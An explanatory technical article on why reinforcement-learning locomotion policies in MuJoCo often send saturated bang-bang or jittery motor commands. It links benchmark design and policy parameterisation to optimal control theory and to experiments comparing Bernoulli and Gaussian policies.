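# Bang-bang and high-frequency jittering actions in learned locomotion policies

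## How simulated locomotion policies act and how they are scored

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its settings to increase the total of later rewards. Since about 2015, researchers have tested these methods on simulated animals and robots that must learn to walk, run or hop, mostly in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Many of the resulting controllers run fast and score well, but their motor commands stay at the maximum, jump from one extreme to the other, or shake back and forth tens of times a second. Control that uses only the two extremes is called *bang-bang control*, and the shaking is called *jitter*. Neither harms a simulated body, but they make a real motor heat up and wear out.

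### The control loop

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) computes how a body made of rigid links moves when its joints push and its feet hit the ground. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron et al., 2018) describes one such body, the Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane and has six simulated motors, called actuators. At every control step, the simulator passes 17 measurements of the body to the policy, a neural network that turns them into an action. The action is six commands, one per actuator, each between -1 and 1. The motor pushes at full strength in one direction at 1, at full strength in the other at -1, and not at all at 0. The simulator holds these commands fixed while it moves the physics forward by a few milliseconds, then returns a reward and the next 17 measurements.

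The Control Suite tasks in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski et al., 2021) run at 40 to 100 control steps per second, so each step lasts 10 to 25 milliseconds. A command can change only once per step and a full oscillation takes two steps, so the fastest possible shaking is 20 to 50 cycles per second, far above any runner's stride rate. Real robots may run at more than 100 control steps per second.

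The Cheetah's reward depends only on its forward speed v. The reward is v/10 for speeds between 0 and 10 metres per second, 0 below that range and 1 above it. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Running at 5 metres per second throughout earns 0.5 per step, for a return of 500. Benchmark tables compare algorithms by their return. During training, most algorithms maximise a slightly different sum, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead, or one second at 100 steps per second, is reduced to 37% of its original size.

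### Gaussian policies, limits and noise

In many algorithms the network does not pick the command outright. It outputs a mean μ for each actuator, usually together with a spread σ, and the policy draws the command from the bell curve these two define:

a = μ(s) + σ(s) · ε

Here s is the state of the body and ε is random noise, drawn independently at each step from a standard normal distribution. The noise helps the policy learn by making it try commands near the current mean. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2016) describes the update as shifting the mean towards actions that earned more than expected.

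Samples from a bell curve can fall outside the range an actuator accepts, so they have to be clipped or squashed to fit. Clipping replaces every value above 1 with 1 and every value below -1 with -1. If the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, about 37% of the commands end up exactly at the upper limit. Squashing passes each sample through the function tanh, which maps every number to a value between -1 and 1, so a raw 1 becomes 0.76, a raw 2 becomes 0.96 and a raw 3 becomes 0.995. Squashed commands never quite reach the limit, but the difference between 0.995 and 1 is negligible for a motor.

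Whether actions are clipped or squashed, the network can put its mean far outside the range. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, clipping turns practically every sample into exactly 1, and squashing puts about 98% of samples above 0.96. The policy then behaves like a bang-bang controller even though it is defined as a Gaussian. Clipping also leaves nothing to push the mean back into range, since raw values of 1.5 and 5 produce the same motion and the same reward. Peng and van de Panne guarded against this by changing the update. When a mean is already outside the range and the next update would push it further out, their method pulls it back toward the limit instead.

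At test time, researchers commonly switch the noise off and send the mean, which can greatly change both jitter and saturation (commands at or near a limit). If the network outputs a mean of 0 with a spread of 0.3 at every step, sampled commands differ from one step to the next by 0.34 on average, while the mean stays constant. With a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1, about 38% of clipped samples hit a limit, but the policy never hits one when it sends the mean.

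The noise also pushes the body into postures that the noiseless policy would not have reached, so a policy trained with noise meets some unfamiliar states when it runs without it. Peng and van de Panne reduced this mismatch by adding noise at every step early in training and at only a fifth of the steps later on. The interpretation of a saturation or jitter figure depends heavily on whether the experimenters recorded the policy with or without noise.

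### The learning algorithms

Most of the algorithms in this literature train a second network next to the policy, the critic, which predicts how much return will follow. Its usual output is the action value Q, defined by a recursion:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

The value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of continuing from the next state s′ with the policy π. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than what the policy would normally do, where V(s) is the value of the state under the policy's usual behaviour. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) divides the common algorithms by whether they use Q or the advantage. DDPG, TD3 and SAC adjust the policy to raise Q, while PPO makes actions with a positive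 advantage more probable.

| Algorithm | How it picks a command | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) | Gaussian sample | Favours actions with a positive advantage; limits the size of each policy update; uses fresh experience only |
| SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) | Gaussian sample, usually squashed | Raises Q plus a bonus for staying random |
| MPO (Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization) | Gaussian sample | Weights sampled actions by their Q, then fits the policy to the weighted sample |
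| DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) | One fixed output per state, plus added noise in training | Moves the output in the direction in which Q rises |
| TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG) | As DDPG | As DDPG, with two critics, the lower of which sets the learning target, and rarer policy updates |
| DQN (Deep Q-Network) | Picks from a finite list of actions | Learns a Q for every listed action and takes the highest |

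Of the six algorithms, all except PPO also learn from old experience stored in a replay memory. In their standard forms, none of them compares a command with the previous one.

### Two benchmark families

Both families of tasks run on MuJoCo. The older one came out with OpenAI Gym, a software library whose successor is Gymnasium. *Gymnasium* (2024) counts eleven MuJoCo environments, of which locomotion papers use HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant most. The newer family is the Control Suite of Tassa and colleagues. *V-Simba* (2026) still calls it a standard benchmark, with tasks that range from one actuator to 38.

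Returns on the Control Suite and Gymnasium can't be compared directly. A Control Suite reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step, so a return always falls between 0 and 1,000, and 900 means roughly the same thing on any task. Gymnasium's tasks have no common scale. In the tests of Mysore and colleagues, SAC averaged about 3,366 on Ant and about -6 on Reacher, an arm that must touch a target, and a reader who doesn't know the tasks can't judge from either number whether the agent did well. According to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), the lack of a common scale was one of the reasons for building the Control Suite. Even tasks with similar names are scored differently, so a return of 800 is very good on the Control Suite's Cheetah but poor on Gymnasium's HalfCheetah.

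Control Suite episodes have no terminal state, so when a walker falls, the episode continues to step 1,000 and the walker can get up again. In Gymnasium, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant episodes normally end when the body leaves a healthy posture, and the agent earns no further reward. Gymnasium's locomotion rewards also typically include a penalty for the size of the commands, while most Control Suite tasks have no such penalty.

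### Saturation, bang-bang switching and jitter

Saturation and jitter can occur separately, though papers on rough control often conflate them. For an actuator whose actions range from -1 to 1, the sequence +1, +1, +1, +1 over successive steps is saturated but steady, since the motor pushes as hard as it can throughout. The sequence +0.1, -0.1, +0.1, -0.1 is jittery but never comes near a limit. The sequence +1, -1, +1, -1 is both saturated and jittery.

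Bang-bang control includes flipping between extremes at every step, but also much calmer behaviour. A policy that sends +1 for thirty steps and then -1 for thirty steps uses only the extremes, yet at 100 steps per second it completes one cycle every 0.6 seconds, about the pace of a stride. A histogram of its commands is identical to that of a policy that flips at every step, half at +1 and half at -1, because a histogram doesn't record their order. Frequent extreme commands are therefore not enough to show jitter, which can only be detected with a measurement that preserves the sequence.

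Still, extreme commands can cause jitter. Mysore and colleagues built a toy task with no body and no noise, where a single number has to follow a target. The agent sees the gap between the two and its action moves the number directly, so the ideal action equals the gap. TD3 instead learned a nearly two-valued response, with a large push up when the gap was positive and a large push down when it was negative. Near the target, a large push overshoots, the gap changes sign, and the next push goes the other way. The commands oscillated for as long as the agent tried to hold the target, and the other algorithms they tested responded similarly. They tentatively suggest that training did not fix this because a policy that learns to oscillate early on gets stuck, and small improvements cannot get it out.

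### Early reports

Researchers noticed odd movement before anyone studied it systematically. In 2016 Peng and van de Panne trained a simulated dog to imitate a reference gait by commanding joint torques, and described its motion as unnatural and jittery. The dog was surprisingly robust on bumpy ground. They suspected that the shaking kept its trunk from resting on the ground long enough to trigger the rule that ended an episode after a fall. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues remarked in *Learning to Run challenge* (2018) that successful policies on the OpenAI Gym tasks typically moved unnaturally.

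*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019), a paper on robot hands, states that agents trained only on reward often converge on bang-bang control, which "may be optimal in terms of returns" but can still damage the robot. The paper gives this as motivation for its method and does not measure it.

In *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, Novati and Koumoutsakos (2018) trained DDPG on the OpenAI Gym tasks and tracked how far the current policy had drifted from the behaviour stored in its replay memory. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On the Walker task, which has six actuators, the divergence reaches its maximum of 300 when a policy has flipped every command from one limit to the other. During training it stayed around 50,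 which corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.8 per actuator on a range of 2. From this they inferred that the output swings between the extremes, probably because the critic has learned no peak inside the range. DDPG adjusts each command to raise the critic's estimate, so if the estimate keeps rising towards a limit, the command ends up at that limit. They concluded that without constraints on the policy, DDPG often finds only bang-bang schemes. However, the divergence compares older and newer versions of a policy in the same state, so it provides little information about how commands change from one step to the next within a run.

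Bang-bang control also appeared in the 2017 Learning to Run competition, which used a different simulator, OpenSim, and muscles instead of motors. A controller sent 18 muscle commands between 0 and 1 every 10 milliseconds for up to 1,000 steps. The organisers, Kidziński and colleagues, report that 442 teams took part. The score was essentially distance covered, because a mistake left the intended penalty for ligament strain very small. Of the nine top teams whose reports the organisers read, six had built on DDPG, the algorithm that Novati and Koumoutsakos examined. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) presents eight of the entries, and Jaśkowski and colleagues described theirs in a separate paper. Seyde and colleagues count both publications among the works that used bang-bang control when most researchers were trying to avoid it.

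As late as 2021, Seyde and colleagues described the preference for extreme commands as "colloquially known". The early reports also disagree about its cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that extreme commands may earn the most reward, in which case a policy restricted to them should lose little or nothing. Novati and Koumoutsakos blame an inaccurate critic, which implies that a better learner should reach the same return with gentler commands. The cause may differ from task to task, and knowing it would not explain jitter, since a policy can use only extreme commands and switch between them just a few times per stride. The remaining questions are which algorithms produce jitter, whether high returns depend on it, and why a policy with jitter can score as well as one without it.

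## What optimal control theory predicts about extreme actions

Huang and colleagues' remark that extreme commands may earn the most reward resembles an older idea in optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system as well as possible. By 1950, engineers assumed from intuition that the quickest way to bring a machine to rest is to push at full strength the whole time, varying only the direction. Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1956) proved this in *On the “bang-bang” control problem* for linear systems that settle when nothing pushes them. Bushaw, LaSalle and Rose had already proved other cases.

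Their system has a state of n numbers, and each component of the control input must stay between -1 and 1. The task is to bring the state to zero in the least time. They proved that at least one fastest solution keeps every component at either -1 or 1 at all times. If the system on its own settles without oscillating, at n distinct rates, each component needs to change sign at most n - 1 times.

The proof is geometric. For each time t, Bellman and colleagues considered the set of starting states that some allowed push can bring to zero by then. This set is convex and grows with t, so at the shortest possible time the actual starting state lies on its edge. The push that brings this state to zero goes as far as possible in some fixed direction. It therefore maximises a weighted sum of its components, which is largest when every component is at a limit. LaSalle extended the theory to linear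 systems whose coefficients change over time, and published on it in *Time Optimal Control Systems* (1959) and *The 'bang-bang' principle* (1960).

A running robot has nonlinear dynamics, and its task is not to come to rest. The maximum principle, which Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956, applies to such problems. *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle* portrays the principle's discovery as a contest between Pontryagin, Boltyanskii and Gamkrelidze on one side and Bellman, Hestenes and Isaacs on the other.

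### The condition for a best action

Seyde and colleagues apply the principle to systems of the form

s′ = f(s) + g(s)·a, with -1 ≤ a ≤ 1

Here s is the state and s′ is its rate of change. The term f(s) is the motion without any command, and g(s) is the effect of one unit of command. Both can depend on the state in complicated ways, but the command must enter linearly, so doubling it doubles its effect. Many robot models have this form, as Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021) note in *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*. The form fits less exactly while a foot strikes or slips, because the contact force then depends on the joint torques too.

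The controller should maximise the total of r(s) - c(a) over time, where r is the reward for the state and c is a penalty on the size of the command. The immediate reward is a poor guide to the right command, because a push changes the speed only gradually and the reward comes later. Choosing the command therefore also requires the *costate* p, a list with one number per component of the state. Each number is the rate at which total future reward would rise with a small increase in that component now. If a little more forward speed now leads to more reward later, the costate for speed is positive.

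The *Hamiltonian* combines present and future:

H = r(s) - c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·a)

The Hamiltonian H adds the reward earned at this instant to the rate at which the current motion improves the prospects for later reward. According to the maximum principle, the action at every instant of an optimal run maximizes H over the allowed actions. Computing the costate p is usually hard, because the state evolves forward from a known start while p has to satisfy conditions at the end. But the general shape of the best action can be derived without computing p.

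Only two terms of H contain the action. With w = p·g(s), the future reward gained per unit of command, the best action is the one that maximises

w·a - c(a)

A robot with several actuators has a separate w for each. If the action cost is a sum over actuators, the controller can choose each command independently. Lutter and colleagues derive the same rule for discounted rewards, so discounting changes the value of w but not the formula.

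### Three kinds of action cost

Without an action cost, w·a is a straight line over the range from -1 to 1, so it is highest at one end. The best command is 1 when w is positive and -1 when w is negative. The size of w makes no difference, so the best command uses full force even when it matters very little. Six of the eight Control Suite tasks that Seyde and colleagues list have no action cost.

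Suppose the penalty is c·|a|, as when fuel use is proportional to thrust. Each unit of command then gains at most |w| and adds a penalty of c. The best command is 0 when |w| is below c and again a full 1 or -1 when |w| is above c, a pattern called bang-off-bang control.

A quadratic cost, c·a², finally makes intermediate commands worthwhile. The expression w·a - c·a² is a parabola with its peak at w/(2c). If the peak lies outside the allowed range, the nearest limit is the best available choice:

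a = w/(2c), clipped to the range from -1 to 1

*Policy iteration for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations with control constraints* (2020) gives the general version, for several actuators and any convex set of allowed commands. The command is intermediate only while |w| is below 2c, where c is the weight on the quadratic action cost. If w were spread evenly between -1 and 1, no commands would saturate at c = 0.5, 80% would at c = 0.1, and 98% would at c = 0.01. A reward with a quadratic action cost can therefore still have a nearly bang-bang optimum. These percentages only illustrate the trend, because changing c in a real task would also change w.

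Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2019) warn in *HJB Optimal Feedback Control with Deep Differential Value Functions and Action Constraints* that clipping an unbounded solution is optimal only for linear systems. This is consistent with the formula, because its w has to come from the problem with limits, where the future reward already reflects the motors' limits. If an engineer solves the problem without limits and then clips the answer, w is generally wrong.

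The same paper derives the cost that makes a desired policy optimal. For one such cost, with weight β, the optimal command is tanh(w/β), a smooth function of w that stays within the limits. At w = 0.5, the command is 0.46 when β is 1 and 0.9999 when β is 0.1. As β shrinks to zero, the curve approaches the two-valued bang-bang rule.

Seyde and colleagues illustrated the three cases on a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. They computed the optimal policies with value iteration, a method that repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value. The optimal policy used two action values without an action cost, three with the absolute cost, and a continuous range with the quadratic cost.

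### Moving a mass by one metre

A simple example is a mass of 1 kilogram that starts at rest and must come to rest 1 metre away, pushed by a force of at most 1 newton. At full force it covers the first half metre in 1 second and reaches 1 metre per second. Full braking then takes another second, for a total of 2 seconds. With half the force, each half of the trip takes 1.41 seconds and the whole trip about 2.83.

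The maximum principle explains why the fastest plan has a single switch. Liberzon's textbook on optimal control shows that, for this system, the costate's position component is constant and its velocity component, which here equals w, changes linearly with time. w therefore crosses zero at most once, so the force changes direction at most once. At 100 control steps per second, the optimal run consists of 100 commands of +1 followed by 100 of -1. All 200 are saturated, but the command changes only once. A policy that alternated between +1 and -1 at every step would use the same commands in a different order, but would move the mass only 1 centimetre in the same 2 seconds.

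For this task, the theory predicts saturation without jitter. A gentler plan is only slightly slower. The table shows the plan that minimizes squared force for each of several travel times. Each plan follows the clipped formula, with full force at first, a steady ramp from +1 to -1 in the middle, and full braking at the end.

| Travel time | Share of time at full force | Squared force, summed over the trip |
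|---|---|---|
| 2.00 s | 100% | 2.00 |
| 2.02 s | 76% | 1.69 |
| 2.10 s | 47% | 1.36 |
| 2.45 s | 0% | 0.82 |

Taking 5% longer cuts saturation by more than half and the squared force by about a third. Even when the best plan is entirely bang-bang, a plan that isn't can score nearly as well. A benchmark that compares policies by return alone will still rank the 2.00-second plan higher, however small its lead.

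### Singular arcs and chattering

Without an action cost, every command gives the same H when w is exactly zero, so the rule doesn't specify which command to use. If w is zero only for an instant, that instant marks a switch. If w stays at zero for a while, that stretch is a *singular arc*, and the maximum principle alone no longer determines the command.

Liberzon gives an example in which the time-optimal command never reaches its limits, even without a penalty on actions. The system has two state variables, x and y. The command sets the rate at which y changes, and x changes at the rate y² - 1. The task is to get from x = 1, y = 0 to x = 0, y = 0 as fast as possible. Since x falls fastest when y is zero, the best command is 0 throughout, and the trip takes 1 unit of time.

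A policy that can only send +1 or -1 has to approximate a command of zero by switching between them. If it alternates every 0.1 units of time, y stays close to zero and the trip takes about 0.3% longer than the optimum. Alternating every 0.01 units reduces the extra time to about 0.003%. Faster switching is always slightly better here, so no best two-valued plan exists. *Optimal multi-parameter control of trapped active matter* (2026) describes the same limit in a physics problem, in which faster and faster switching between extremes averages out to an intermediate value. On a singular arc, then, rapid switching can be worthwhile for a policy restricted to extreme commands, while a policy with the full range could send the intermediate command directly.

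Optimal control theory also does not determine the action where the reward is flat. The Cheetah's reward stops rising at 10 metres per second. If a runner could stay safely above that speed, small changes in its state would not affect the reward, so w would be zero and a smooth command would score no better than a shaky one.

Rapid switching can also be optimal for a policy that can use the full range of actions. In *Fuller's problem*, the mass from the previous example must again come to rest at a target, but the controller now minimises the squared distance to the target, summed over time. In Liberzon's account, the optimal force is always at a limit and switches infinitely often before the mass arrives. The optimal controller brakes slightly too late, because getting close sooner outweighs a small overshoot, then corrects the overshoot slightly too late as well, and so on. Control theorists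 call this *chattering*. If the distance is raised to a different power before summing, one switch is enough for powers up to about 0.35, and the optimal force chatters for higher powers.

Chattering also occurs in problems other than Fuller's. According to *Packings of Smoothed Polygons* (2024), Kupka later proved that chattering solutions to the maximum principle's conditions are ubiquitous once the state has enough dimensions. *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* (2017) mentions examples of chattering from astronautics, robotics and economics. The theory therefore cannot rule out chattering for a simulated animal with dozens of state variables.

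Optimal chattering looks different from a policy that shakes for a whole episode. In Fuller's problem, each interval between switches is about 24% as long as the one before. If the first lasts 1 second, the next ones last 0.24, 0.058 and 0.014 seconds, and the fifth would be shorter than one step of a simulator running at 100 steps per second. Such a simulator could reproduce only a short burst of switches near the target.

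Chattering can also save very little time. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) compares two plans for a system in which the command sets the fourth derivative of position. The chattering plan takes about 12.6645 units of time and the plan without chattering 12.6667, a difference of 0.017%, although simpler S-shaped plans can be much slower. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation control* (2013) adds a penalty on the total amount by which the command changes over a run. Infinitely many full switches would make this penalty infinite, so giving it even a very small weight rules them out. Under suitable conditions, the modified problem approaches the original one as the weight goes to zero.

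### Time steps and disturbances

The maximum principle applies to continuous time, but a simulator runs in fixed steps. The discrete version that Seyde and colleagues cite requires a convex set of actions, in which every value between two allowed values is also allowed. This includes the range from -1 to 1 but excludes a set with only the values -1 and 1. They argue that the steps in their tasks are short enough for the continuous theory to be a good approximation. In the example of the mass, if the ideal moment to switch falls halfway through a step, a command of 0 for that step is better than either extreme, so the optimum has one intermediate command among many extreme ones.

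Fixed time steps can also cause jitter once the mass has reached the target. If the only commands are +1 and -1, the mass can't rest there. At 100 steps per second, switching between them at every step can keep it within a band about 0.025 millimetres wide. This is the most jittery command signal possible, but the mass moves so little that a reward based on its position would hardly change.

The optimal command is still bang-bang if random disturbances simply add to the motion, because the command still enters linearly, but it can switch more often. In the fastest plan, the mass brakes along the exact boundary between states where the command is +1 and states where it is -1. A small push to one side of the boundary reverses the command, and the next push may reverse it again. A plan that switches once under perfect conditions can therefore switch many times when the body is shaken or its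 sensors are noisy.

### From an optimum to a learned policy

The maximum principle gives necessary conditions, which every optimal run meets but a run that is not optimal can meet too. These conditions can also mislead when no optimum exists. Liberzon illustrates this with a deliberately flawed proof that 1 is the largest whole number. Any larger candidate N has a square bigger than N, so only 1 can be the largest. The proof fails because it assumes that a largest whole number exists. Existence theorems guarantee an optimum for many problems in which commands can take any value from -1 to 1 and enter linearly. A trained policy is still not guaranteed to be optimal, because learning can stop well short of the best return.

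Nevertheless, the same algebra applies to policies that are far from optimal. Over a short control step Δt, the action value Q that a critic estimates depends on the command approximately through

Δt·(w·a - c(a))

where w now measures the future reward under the current policy. Without an action cost this is close to a straight line, so even a perfect critic would favour a limit. Any algorithm that adjusts its policy to raise Q would then push the commands outwards from the start of training. This weakens the argument of Novati and Koumoutsakos, who attributed DDPG's extreme commands to a critic that had learned no peak inside the range. On a task without an action cost, there is usually no such peak to learn. Their argument is stronger on the OpenAI Gym tasks they used, which typically have an action cost, but even there a correct critic has an inner peak only while |w| is below 2c.

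The formula also suggests how a learned policy could jitter when the optimal policy does not. The difference in Q between full force one way and full force the other way is 2·w·Δt, or only 0.02·w at 100 steps per second. When w is near zero, a small error in the critic can change which of the two has the higher estimated Q, and the bang-bang rule then switches the command from one extreme to the other. If the error changes sign from one state to the next, the command changes sign too.

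## Experiments that allow only the two extreme commands

According to optimal control theory, the best policy for a task without an action penalty rarely needs commands other than the two extremes. In 2021, Seyde and colleagues tested whether this also holds for policies learned by trial and error. They modified the policies in four existing learning algorithms so that every actuator received full force in one direction or the other, then compared the returns with those of the original Gaussian policies.

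### From a Gaussian to a Bernoulli policy

The network of a Bernoulli policy outputs a single probability p for each actuator instead of a mean and a spread, and the policy sends 1 with probability p and -1 otherwise. A body with N actuators has 2^N possible actions, or 64 for the six actuators of the Cheetah and about 275 billion for the 38 of the Control Suite's Dog. The network doesn't have to rank them all because it sets a separate probability for each actuator. These probabilities depend on the state, so the policy can learn when to switch, to the nearest control step, but it can't send a command between -1 and 1.

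Restricting a policy to the two extreme commands is easy for some algorithms and awkward for others. PPO only makes actions more or less probable, so it works whether the policy chooses between two values or samples from a Gaussian.

SAC uses the slope of the critic, Q, to determine whether to raise or lower μ. This works because its Gaussian sample is μ + σ·ε, so a small change in μ moves the command by the same amount. A Bernoulli sample doesn't change smoothly with p. If p rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the command usually stays the same but occasionally jumps from -1 to 1. Seyde and colleagues therefore used the *straight-through estimator*, which passes the sampled -1 or 1 to the critic but computes the update as if the command had moved smoothly with p.

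This shortcut gives a biased estimate whenever Q is curved. Suppose that for a single actuator Q is 0.1·a + a², which is 1.1 at a = 1 and 0.9 at a = -1. The better command is 1, so p should rise, and the true gradient with respect to p is 0.2. But at p = 0.1 the policy mostly sends -1, where the slope of Q is negative, so the straight-through estimate averages -3.0 and p falls. The estimate would be exact if Q were linear, and without an action cost the true Q is nearly linear over one short control step. But a critic trained only on commands of -1 and 1 has no data on the values between them, so its slopes at the two ends may be wrong.

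MPO avoids the problem because it weights sampled actions by their Q values and doesn't use the slope of Q. Suppose half of the samples for one actuator are 1, and the weighting makes each of them count three times as much as a -1. Then 75% of the weight is on 1, and the fit moves p from 0.5 towards 0.75, within a limit on how much one update can change the policy. This calculation requires only the values of Q at the two extremes. Seyde and colleagues therefore chose MPO for most of their follow-up tests.

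The remaining algorithm, DreamerV2, takes camera images as input instead of joint positions and speeds. It learns a model that predicts what will happen next and trains the policy on runs generated by that model. Its updates combine PPO's probability-based method with slopes, so the Bernoulli version again needs the straight-through estimator. Seyde and colleagues also tried the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which replaces the two-valued sample with a smooth approximation, and saw no improvement.

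### Returns on the Control Suite

The experiments cover eight tasks. Five involve walking or running: Cheetah Run, Walker Walk, Quadruped Run, Humanoid Walk and Dog Walk. In Cartpole Swingup, a cart on a rail has to swing a pole upright and balance it. A sparse variant gives a reward only when the pole is close to the goal. In Finger Spin, a jointed finger has to keep a hinged object turning. Only Cartpole Swingup and Humanoid Walk have an action penalty.

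Seyde and colleagues trained each version with four random seeds, using the default settings from each algorithm's published code. That code came with Gaussian policies, so if the defaults favour either kind of policy, it is probably the Gaussian. For PPO, they also gave the Gaussian policy a separate spread for each actuator because this improved its performance.

In most combinations of task and algorithm, the Bernoulli and Gaussian policies reached about the same performance, and in some the Bernoulli policy did better. This held for very different algorithms, both model-based and model-free, and for learning from images as well as from joint measurements, so a peculiarity of one algorithm is unlikely to explain it.

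The returns can be compared only roughly, because Seyde and colleagues present them as curves, without a table of final values, and ran each version only four times. If final returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 50 points on a scale of 1,000, the difference between two four-run averages is uncertain by about 87 points either way. A modest loss on a single task could go unnoticed, although a consistent loss across many tasks and algorithms should be visible. Some tasks also cap the reward. On Walker Walk, it stops rising once the walker is upright and moving at walking speed, so two good policies can both score close to the maximum even if their commands are very different.

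Bang-bang policies have remained competitive since then. Bang-bang MPO got the highest return on Walker Run in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026), but the comparison did not include a Gaussian policy.

### Where the restricted policies did worse

On Cartpole Swingup, the Bernoulli policy swings the pole up and keeps it there, but its return is lower. Balancing an upright pole takes only tiny pushes, but the policy must apply full force at every step, so it incurs the full action penalty for as long as the pole stands. MPO could avoid this penalty when it had zero as a third option, which supports this explanation.

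Humanoid Walk has a similar action penalty. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, which implements the task for a different simulator, the reward for small commands is 1 - a², where a is the command, averaged over the actuators. A policy that sends only -1 and 1 always gets zero for this part of the reward.

SAC did worse with a Bernoulli policy on the Cartpole tasks because of the algorithm itself. SAC gives the policy a bonus for randomness, measured as entropy, and automatically adjusts the size of the bonus to keep the entropy near a target. A Gaussian policy's entropy can be negative, while the entropy of a choice between two commands lies between 0 and 0.69 per actuator. A common target for Gaussian policies is -1 per actuator. A Bernoulli policy's entropy is always above that, so SAC would keep shrinking the bonus almost to nothing. Seyde and colleagues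 mention this difference in scale and found that the policy could settle too early, especially on tasks with few actuators.

DreamerV2 performed poorly on Finger Spin with a Bernoulli policy. It also had some trouble with a Gaussian policy, while PPO, SAC and MPO learned the task more easily. Seyde and colleagues suspect that the model of the environment is hard to learn from images of this task, and that training data containing only extreme commands may make it harder.

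Neither algorithm-specific failure happened on a walking or running task, and the performance loss on Cartpole Swingup comes from the reward for small commands. The experiments provide no evidence that a policy needs intermediate commands to score well on locomotion tasks without an action cost.

### What unrestricted policies send

A Bernoulli policy could match the return of a Gaussian policy even if the two act quite differently. To see whether the Gaussian policies used the intermediate commands available to them, Seyde and colleagues recorded fully trained MPO policies for 1,000 steps and sorted each actuator's commands into 11 bins.

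On Finger Spin, Walker Walk and Quadruped Run, the commands clustered at the two ends of the range. On Cartpole Swingup, the policy used extreme commands to swing the pole up and commands near zero to balance it. The action cost applied during both phases, but the reward for a fast swing-up evidently outweighed it. On Humanoid Walk, some actuators received mostly extreme commands and others did not, and the pattern varied between training runs. An action cost therefore does not reliably keep a policy away from the limits, and policies for the same body can succeed with different mixtures of commands.

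On their project page, Seyde and colleagues describe the histograms as distributions of action samples, so the histograms include the policy's random noise. This limits how they can be interpreted, because noise alone can fill the outermost bins. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 41% of clipped commands would land in the two outermost bins, compared with 18% if the commands were spread evenly.

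In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of the mean from that of the noise for a different algorithm and body. They used PPO to train a simulated pair of legs to walk, driven by 80 muscles with commands from 0 to 1. About 89% of the commands were within 0.05 of a limit. When they recalculated this share for the same states, it was 84% without the noise, and 78% with the noise but with every mean moved to the middle of the range. Either the means or the noise alone was enough to put most commands near the limits.

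In the same experiments, a policy that moved the same skeleton with 14 motors instead of muscles sent only about 10% of its commands near a limit. Extreme commands are common in learned locomotion but far from universal, even among policies trained with the same algorithm.

The evidence about the Gaussian policy's means is better for a much simpler task, the pendulum without an action cost, where value iteration provides the optimal policy for comparison. Seyde and colleagues found that the Gaussian policy learned roughly the same two-valued rule as the Bernoulli policy on this task. But a pendulum has only one motor and two state variables, so the result shows what a Gaussian policy can learn and is weak evidence of what it does on a quadruped.

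### Imitating a Gaussian teacher

The return after training depends on both the best policy a network can express and how easily the algorithm finds a good one. A Bernoulli policy uses full-strength commands from the start, so it reaches more distant states. Seyde and colleagues also saw this advantage in their tests with sparse rewards. A Bernoulli policy might match a Gaussian one because its better exploration makes up for its cruder control.

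To separate the two, the experimenters replaced the search for reward with *behavioural cloning*, in which one policy learns to copy another. The teacher was a fully trained Gaussian policy. Each student controlled the body while the teacher supplied the command it would have chosen in each state the student reached. One student was Gaussian and learned to make the teacher's commands as probable as possible. The other was a Bernoulli policy and learned from the teacher's commands after they were converted to the two extremes.

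A student of this kind doesn't need to discover the gait. If the teacher's performance depended on fine gradations of force, the conversion would remove them, and the Bernoulli student should do worse than the Gaussian student. It did about as well on every task except Humanoid, so better exploration doesn't explain why extreme commands are enough on those tasks.

Seyde and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the teachers themselves act in a bang-bang manner. This is a weaker inference, because a Bernoulli student can match the average command of a teacher that uses moderate commands. Suppose the teacher's command has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the conversion turns positive samples into 1 and negative ones into -1. About 73% of the samples are positive, so the student learns to output 1 with probability 0.73, and its average command is about 0.45. That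 is fairly close to the teacher's average, even though the individual commands are very different. If the body smooths out the rapid changes, the student can move much as the teacher does and earn a similar return.

Because the student visits states that its own actions produce, it can also learn to correct its overshoots. After too strong a push, the teacher's preferred command may have the opposite sign, and the student then pushes back at full force. This would keep the body close to the right motion but require frequent switching. The Bernoulli student could therefore get good returns whether the teacher was itself bang-bang or used intermediate commands that the student roughly reproduced by switching between the extremes.

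The histograms suggest why Humanoid is the exception. Its Gaussian policies used intermediate commands on some joints, and the conversion would turn a command of 0.1 into a push ten times as strong. Such errors can easily unbalance a tall body on two legs. The action cost adds to the lost reward, since the student earns nothing for small commands even while it walks. Seyde and colleagues do not test how much each factor contributes.

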